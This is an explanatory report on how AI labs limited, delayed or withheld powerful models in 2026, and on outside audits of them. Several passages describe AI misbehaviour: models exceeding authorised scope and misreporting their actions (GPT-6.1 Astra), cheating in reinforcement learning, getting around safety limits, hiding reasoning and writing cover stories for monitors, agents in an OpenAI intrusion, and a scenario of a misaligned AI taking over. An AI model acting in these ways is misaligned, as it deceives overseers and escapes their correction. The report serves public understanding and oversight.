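Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May gives the first results. In about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

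Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total. It published more about open-source software, where it had itself scanned over 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious open-source flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked them | 1,752 |
| They proved to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| People confirmed the high or critical rating | 1,094 |
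| Anthropic reported them to maintainers (some unchecked, at the maintainers' request) | 530 |
| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of many. If the share confirmed as serious, 62.4%, holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them. This figure is early because most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before anyone publishes a flaw. Anthropic may also have missed unannounced patches, but it conceded that the low number reflected a real problem. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked the company to report more slowly.

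Companies did much better at patching with a weaker model that was already public. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this is because they were mostly fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer. The comparison is loose because the severity of those flaws is unknown. Still, it suggests that a shortage of people to write and check patches held back open-source projects more than a shortage of powerful models did.

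### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released Fable 5, saying in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and it was able to launch Fable 5 so soon by giving up much of the precision. Fable 5's classifiers are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most questions about biology and chemistry trigger them, including harmless ones, so a biologist would trigger them constantly.

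Outside bug hunters spent more than 1,000 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards, to everyone who already had Mythos Preview. It has to recognise dangerous requests to Fable 5 and judge which users to trust with Mythos 5. It can get either wrong, so it keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days and looks for attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train on this data and logs every time a person reads it. Even so, partners have to accept that Anthropic may hold a record of their unfixed flaws for a month.

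Anthropic can choose which safeguards to remove for each partner. It planned to give some life scientists a version of Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cyber filters on. A hospital's security team needs the cyber filters off, but the biology and chemistry filters can stay on.

In August Anthropic added a way to use Mythos 5 without prompting it directly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can have the model scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. Customers can't ask the model to write an attack. But a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the method is safe only if customers scan code they are responsible for.

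Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing members are moving to the "Specialized Access" level. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, organisations still have to pass vetting to use the latest version. Limited release began as a temporary measure for one model, but it now looks likely to continue with each new model.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

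Google began its limited releases with specialised models. In July it restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners without publishing its selection criteria, as TechRepublic reported in *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September it launched the Fairwind Program for the model's successor. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms, and has more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026).

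Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page sets out conditions that Anthropic's announcements leave vague. Google checks an applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track each employee's use, and may not share or resell the model. They can use it for defence and academic research, including authorised attack simulations and malware analysis.

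Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, was Google's new general-purpose flagship. On 28 October, only selected Fairwind members received it. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) quotes Google as promising a broad release "as soon as possible" once it had gathered feedback and worked on the guardrails. Google had reason for caution. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, with guardrails off, Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding real vulnerabilities and 54.8% on ExploitGym. The restriction therefore had a safety purpose, but almost any amount of work on the guardrails would have met Google's stated condition.

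The restriction lasted 13 days. On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that consumers needed a subscription costing at least $100 a month in the United States.

Thirteen days left partners little time for repairs. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, so even a partner that started scanning on the first day would barely have fixed the first flaws it found. The period makes more sense as a trial of the guardrails. If those guardrails now stop the public from using Carbon's hacking skill, partners with fewer restrictions still have a head start, as Mythos 5 users do over Fable 5 users.

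### Whether a head start works

A model that finds security flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders fix them. The argument for a head start is that defenders who get such a model first can fix many flaws before attackers have one. Flynn calls this period an "adaptation window". The argument holds only if defenders fix the flaws in time, attackers don't get a comparable model first, and nobody outside the selected group gains access to the restricted one.

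A flaw is fixed in time only if users install the patch before attackers exploit it. A published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, and they can now exploit it quickly. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for a publicly known Windows flaw. Releasing many patches in a short time therefore protects people who update quickly but may endanger those who don't.

Reporting was also worryingly slow in May. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 of the nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws it expected to confirm. At that rate, reporting the rest would take about nine months if the reports began with the announcement in April, or 18 months if they began with first staff use in February. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. It has since offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, which could speed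 up the work. The share of flaws patched after the 90 days ran out would be a much better test than the credits or the 14%.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber overtook Mythos 5 on one benchmark in about three months. By September it had scored 86.2% on CyberGym, SC Media reported. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a given vulnerability, which is easier than breaking into a defended network. Google, like Anthropic, had restricted its model to defenders, so the skill had spread to another developer but not necessarily to attackers. But Anthropic can't prevent another company from releasing a comparable model without safeguards.

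Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the programme. A small group that met in a private online channel got in through a contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's habits to guess where the model was. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. It also said it was "investigating a report", which suggests it may have learned of the intrusion from journalists.

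This was less serious than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it found out. But a hostile group would have had about two weeks to look for flaws in other people's software, and by June four times as many organisations had access as in April.

Defenders can also lose access to the model. Red Hot Cyber reported that every Glasswing partner lost Mythos 5 when Anthropic switched off its two new models in response to the US export controls on 12 June.

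### Who counts as a trusted partner

Selective access gives AI companies influence over which security firms do well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access to Mythos Preview, while most of their competitors did not.

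Starting with large suppliers makes sense because a repair to Windows protects everyone who runs it. That justifies letting Microsoft check its own code, but it is a weaker reason for letting a chosen firm build the model into products it sells, which Anthropic began arranging with partners in August. Other firms can register their interest, and the October levels are open to applicants, so the chosen firms' advantage may shrink. Google was also among the first partners, which counts against the idea that Anthropic simply shut out its rivals. Still, Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June.

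Partners' silence is harder to assess. They can't responsibly describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, and by convention they wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears. That doesn't explain why they should keep quiet about how often the model strayed from its task, or whether the access rules seemed adequate. Anthropic's announcements don't set out the partners' contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether partners may discuss these matters. Most of the published results come through Anthropic, which picked the partners and pays for much of their use. Keeping the 150 newer names secret may protect those organisations from intruders who want the model, but it also prevents anyone from asking them about it.

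Executive Order 14409 gives the government a role in choosing trusted partners, but there are no public criteria for who qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write and publish criteria after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These would be "function-based", which presumably means that an organisation would qualify because of what it does rather than its connections. One possible test is Anthropic's estimate of how many people an attack could affect. If the criteria were public, a water company that officials had turned down could argue that it qualified, and a reporter could ask why a firm with no critical role had been let in.

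Published criteria wouldn't prove that officials applied them fairly. The government would also need to publish at least how many organisations of each type it had accepted and refused. Selecting organisations by function alone is not enough either, because those that most need protection may be bad at guarding access to the model. A small hospital group could easily qualify by its function and still be the next place where outsiders gain access. It would be safer for such a group to receive patches from a tool like Claude Security than to receive the model.

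## Choosing between release, delay and internal use only

If a developer doesn't fully trust a strong model, a limited release only postpones the decision about what to do with it. The company can release the model to everyone, delay the release while staff keep using it, or withdraw it from staff as well. It can also stop training stronger models, which keeps the problem from growing but does nothing about the model it already has.

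| | Misuse | Misalignment | Concentration of power | Public understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model | Criminals and defenders both get it, behind whatever safeguards hold | Faults can do harm in more places, but more people look for them | Lowest, since outsiders have roughly what the developer has | Best, since anyone can try it |
| Delay release, keep using it | Lower for now | The model still works on company systems and on its successors | Grows with the delay | Poor; outsiders see some results at most |
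| Stop using it too | Only a thief could misuse it | Ends the risk from this model unless it escapes | The company gives up this model's advantage | Poor, unless the company explains its reasons |
| Stop training stronger models | Unchanged for existing models | Gives safety research time to catch up | Depends on whether rivals stop too | Gives the public time to catch up |

Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos Preview but kept using it. A company gives up less this way than with any other kind of caution, because it loses sales but keeps the model's help with research.

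### The argument against delaying only the release

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project argued in *Beware delaying public deployment* that this kind of caution may do more harm than good. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A company lets staff use a model that can do AI research, and they build a stronger model with it.
2. The older model shapes the aims of the new one. If the older model is misaligned, or loyal to a few people, its successor probably will be too.
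3. The company releases the new model. If that model can't or won't seize power, the company also puts it to work on research, and the cycle starts again.
4. Eventually one of these models is capable enough to seize power once it is in wide use. The disaster follows a public release, but its cause was an earlier decision about internal use.

The project doubts that a last test before release would catch the problem. A model that capable might pretend to be safe, or manoeuvre to get itself released. Competition and the model's usefulness would push the company towards release anyway. The model might also escape, or someone might steal it.

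In *AI 2027*, the project's earlier scenario, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates a company's research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, by which time a safety test before release would be years too late.

Delaying release also has drawbacks. The longer a company keeps its best model to itself, the wider the gap grows between what its AI can do and what the public and most officials have seen. Outsiders can't use the model for safety research or to make better collective decisions, and power becomes concentrated in the company. The project therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

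In a footnote, the project goes further and says it thinks a company whose model is nearly able to automate AI research should release it to the public before using it for that research. This would reverse the usual order. The project concedes that internal use can help a company judge how well aligned a model is, but would rather the company learned this from less dangerous work.

One commenter on the essay suspected that a model in internal use was much more likely to seize power than a released one. If so, a takeover could happen before any release, which would further strengthen the case for controlling internal use. The project's view is that a model would need to be more capable to seize power from inside a company than if it were in wide public use.

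### Misuse, competitors and forecasts

The project accepts that delay reduces misuse over the first weeks or months. It is less sure about the effect over one to five years, because release teaches people what a model can do and lets more defenders prepare. It thinks delay probably makes misuse worse in the long run, because the worst dangers may come from technologies that much stronger AI invents. In that case, a society's general experience with AI would matter more than any particular defence.

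It also discusses, as a serious option, keeping public models permanently well behind internal ones so that defenders always have a large advantage. This might be the best protection against misuse, but it would be expensive and take discipline. If the company abandoned the strategy, the public would get a sudden jump in capability with little preparation.

The project judged the risk of catastrophic misuse to be quite low for models of Mythos Preview's strength, and tentatively favoured releasing them soon after training. Project Glasswing's results are a reason to hesitate, since most of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in late May. Even without causing a global catastrophe, an early release could have led to many break-ins, which a company may also reasonably want to prevent.

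The project thinks faster research by competitors is plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Rivals can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its answers, so everyone reaches dangerous capabilities sooner and the leading company loses some of its time for safety work. The project guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this, and it suggests safeguards that block frontier AI development, such as the classifier on Fable 5. But these safeguards also remove part of the benefit of release, because if the danger comes from one company having AI that speeds up AI research, a public version that refuses to do such research does not reduce that company's advantage.

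How much of this to believe depends on two forecasts: that AI will soon do nearly all AI research, and that a bad aim will carry over from one model to the next. There is no public example of a bad aim carrying over in this way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) should have been unusually good evidence on the first forecast, because METR had a high degree of access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very uncertain about how to interpret what METR had seen.

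If people keep directing most of the research for several years, a few extra weeks of delay add little to the risk of a takeover and may prevent some real attacks. The arguments about power and public understanding are less affected, because they don't depend on a forecast about takeovers. Anthropic's use of Model 2 before outsiders knew of it is already a small example of these concerns.

In July, the project proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is to slow research, force companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

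### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of what users had authorised and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

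Those faults matter at least as much inside OpenAI as outside. An agent that exceeds its instructions may damage a customer's files, while one working on OpenAI's research might damage the next model's training and then give a false account of what it had done. Staff may still be allowed to use a model after its release is cancelled, so by the AI Futures Project's reasoning, cancelling the release addressed the smaller part of the danger. OpenAI did restrict some internal work the same month by pausing training and testing of its most capable models.

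Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection would have more force if OpenAI had released the model, but it applies either way, because OpenAI could apparently have chosen to release it with the same test results. Scrapping the model turned out to cost OpenAI little, because it had released a successor, GPT-6.2, by late November. A company that had to give up a year of sales would find it much harder to stick to its principles.

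### Doubts among staff

On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

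Two dozen is a lot of sources for a story like this, though "many employees" could still be a small share of two large workforces. The sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can run the models they describe. Neither company denies the account in the replies Mills quotes.

The report's technical worries concern internal use more than release. More capable models get better at cheating for high scores in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety limits. Sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. After the July accident, OpenAI relied heavily on monitors that read models' reasoning. If models can fake that reasoning, the monitors will miss the cases that matter most, and withholding the model from customers does not fix that.

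Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, which addresses only half of the concern.

Some insiders would keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. The public has already seen an example of this arrangement, when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Outsiders could study the proof but not the model. Permanent internal use would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would also make the companies' advantage permanent,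 and staff would still be delegating their research to a model they had judged too dangerous for anyone else.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees had already asked for a way to slow down. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". When Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August, 1,324 people had signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

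The signatories feared that automated AI research would make capabilities grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

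The statement therefore binds nobody. Still, companies do automated AI research mostly with their own models on their own servers, so tools for pacing it would have to cover internal use, not just releases.

The signatories turned to government because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. All of them might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws instead called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" among themselves immediately, in a statement on the New York State Assembly (2026) website.

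Most company leaders are willing to slow AI development but not to stop it. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing is both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he expects AI to bring great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Limits measured by perplexity

A slowdown needs some measure of how far each company has gone. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training. Text reaches the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each one the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Then:

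loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = e^loss

In a text of four tokens, one model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. Its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely options. A better model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability is a score that companies agree not to go below.

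OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. Loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%. That rise doesn't clearly show the difference between an early chatbot and a system that can do new mathematics. This is a drawback when loss is used as a safety limit, because nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score.

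Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a definite milestone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up this proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and would require a company to show its safeguards were adequate before it passed each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

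This proposal would partly restrict internal deployment. A company can measure loss during pretraining and stop before the model crosses the limit, so staff would never have a forbidden model to use, which no rule about release can ensure. However, the limit would not restrict what staff did with permitted models or how much further they trained them.

Outsiders can also learn something about the interval from the published scores. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. A company that kept its chart up to date would have trouble hiding another Model 2, provided the new model had better pretraining and the company included it on the chart.

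### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's loss curve and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

One problem is that companies' scores aren't comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. This looks fairly easy to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could readily make a shared set of texts for testing every company's models.

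A more serious objection is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a later model, o3, reached 149 with roughly the same loss. By comparison, Mythos 5 is only 2.4 points ahead of Mythos Preview on what appears to be the same index. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A cap set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have held back the larger GPT-4.5 but hardly anything else that OpenAI released until late 2025.

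Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The staff concerns reported by Mills support this, since the cheating staff described came from reinforcement learning. Companies could also use the wait to invent better training methods. Once the limit rose, or one company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in capability.

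Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project share that worry and also worry that companies could cheat. A company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but a subtler one, such as training on data that happens to worsen the score, could be hard to tell from an honest choice.

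They still think a perplexity limit would be better than no limit, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. But they also find it plausible that today's pretrained models could become superhuman AI researchers with enough further training. A company could then automate its research while obeying the limit, and this is the internal use the project is most concerned about.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would track internal use and its dangers more directly than perplexity does, but they depend more on judgement, and the paper doesn't suggest a limit for any of them.

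### A wait before research use

Anthropic has adopted one restriction that clearly covers its own staff. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it may lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The wait is voluntary, but Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

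The difference matters for the AI Futures Project's idea that release should come before research use. If the wait had applied to Mythos Preview from 24 February, the day staff received it, a 14-day wait would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic announced the model. A 60-day wait would have ended on 25 April, after the announcement and the start of official limited release, and a 90-day wait on 25 May. Even the 90-day wait would have ended about two weeks before Fable 5 launched on 9 June, but it would have given a company eager to start its research a good reason to release sooner.

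A longer wait also makes every exception more valuable, so there is more to gain from evading it. When staff use a new model to fix a bug in shared code, they slightly improve the next model if its training runs on that code. Anthropic would have to draw a line somewhere between that kind of use and letting the model design training runs, and its choice could matter more than the length of the wait.

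## What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait, because they can't see when staff first get a model or what staff do with it over the next two weeks. Most claims about unreleased models are hard to check for similar reasons. The table shows how far public evidence and inside access go towards confirming each of six claims.

| Claim | What anyone can see | What takes access | What no current method settles |
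|---|---|---|---|
| The model exists | Announcements, leaks, published results, traces of break-ins | Training records, staff who can name the models they use | That the company has no other, stronger model |
| Its use began on a certain date | The company's date, if it gives one; a published result shows only that the model existed by then | Logs of who used it and when | Which day counts, if access widened gradually |
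| It can do certain things and no more | Results that others can verify, which show the least it can do | Running the model without its safeguards | The most it can do |
| Staff use it only for certain work | Company statements | Usage logs, permissions, interviews | How much that work speeds up the next model |
| Its weights are secure | Certificates, descriptions of defences | Inspecting servers, staging thefts | That nobody has already copied them |
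| The company reported every incident | Victims' reports, which may reveal gaps | Searching the logs | How many incidents left no recognisable trace |

Most of the last column concerns things that didn't happen or don't exist, which nobody can observe directly. But a company can show how extensively it searched for them. Anthropic said it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, which was more informative than the count alone, although readers still had to trust the search.

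The start date is much easier to check. A company's logs record who used a model and when, so an evaluator with access to them could confirm the date quickly.

### Results without the model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts, roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so anyone with the right software can confirm those results without trusting OpenAI.

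The manuscripts show that OpenAI had a model very good at mathematics by 6 October, but not when it finished training or how long staff had been using it. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If so, it made progress on about 9% of them. Outsiders can count the successes, but they can't check how many problems the model was given or how many prompts it needed. A model that solves a hard problem on the first try is far more capable than one that needs a thousand tries and a team of mathematicians, but the finished proofs may look the same.

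Mathematicians can check every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they can't tell from it how much the Anthropic mathematician who presented it contributed, or what else the unreleased version of Claude can do. The proof also doesn't show whether the model stays within its permissions, which matters more than mathematical skill when a company is deciding what staff may use the model for.

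Outsiders can check even less of what Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods. That is a responsible way to handle weaknesses that attackers could use, but it prevents the public from examining the models or the results. The best outside confirmation comes from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed and which said the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The public still has to take the finding on trust, though trusting an agency is somewhat better than trusting a company.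 The statement did at least reveal that both companies had unreleased models in testing.

Companies chose to publish all of these results, and they naturally choose impressive ones. Victims of attacks find the less flattering evidence, but it may not show them which model was involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 automated actions by its attackers but could not tell at first whose model had carried them out.

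### What access revealed at Anthropic

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

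Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, but readers could not have guessed how close that estimate was to a doubled rate of AI progress. Doubling is one of the tests in Anthropic's policy for a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic promises delays for such models in some circumstances.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also made its own estimate and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, was at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

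Even after eleven weeks inside the company, METR would not have been surprised if progress was running at about 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. What used to be a year's progress would take just over nine months at 1.3 times the old rate but only four months at 3 times, which would leave overseers much less time. The estimate was 1.9 based on scores from Anthropic's own index, but it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that the earlier Anthropic scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

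METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public risk report gave readers much less reason to suspect this.

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR had the right to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and science committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White (2026) said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate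 other AI developers, but accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The explanation is reasonable, since rivals would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. But redactions can hide weak evidence as well as valuable secrets, and readers can't tell which has been removed. Letting a few committee members read the report in confidence would have carried some risk of a leak, but much less risk than publishing it.

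### The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

After the July accident, OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at the company. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the terms they worked under.

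OpenAI set the dates for the investigation to cover, and on 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. The researchers could examine which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI also asked them to consider whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. The agreed period began on 26 June, one day before OpenAI staff let the test run continue despite an alert, but none of the seven questions was about the staff.

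The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts. To test whether this larger set was complete, they picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

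This was a real check on what OpenAI had handed over, but it was possible only because OpenAI chose to extend the researchers' access. Under the original plan, they would have had less than a quarter of the transcripts. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so AI agents did much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected any. METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either.

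OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although it had agreed from the start that METR could describe the general terms. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim passages in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they note.

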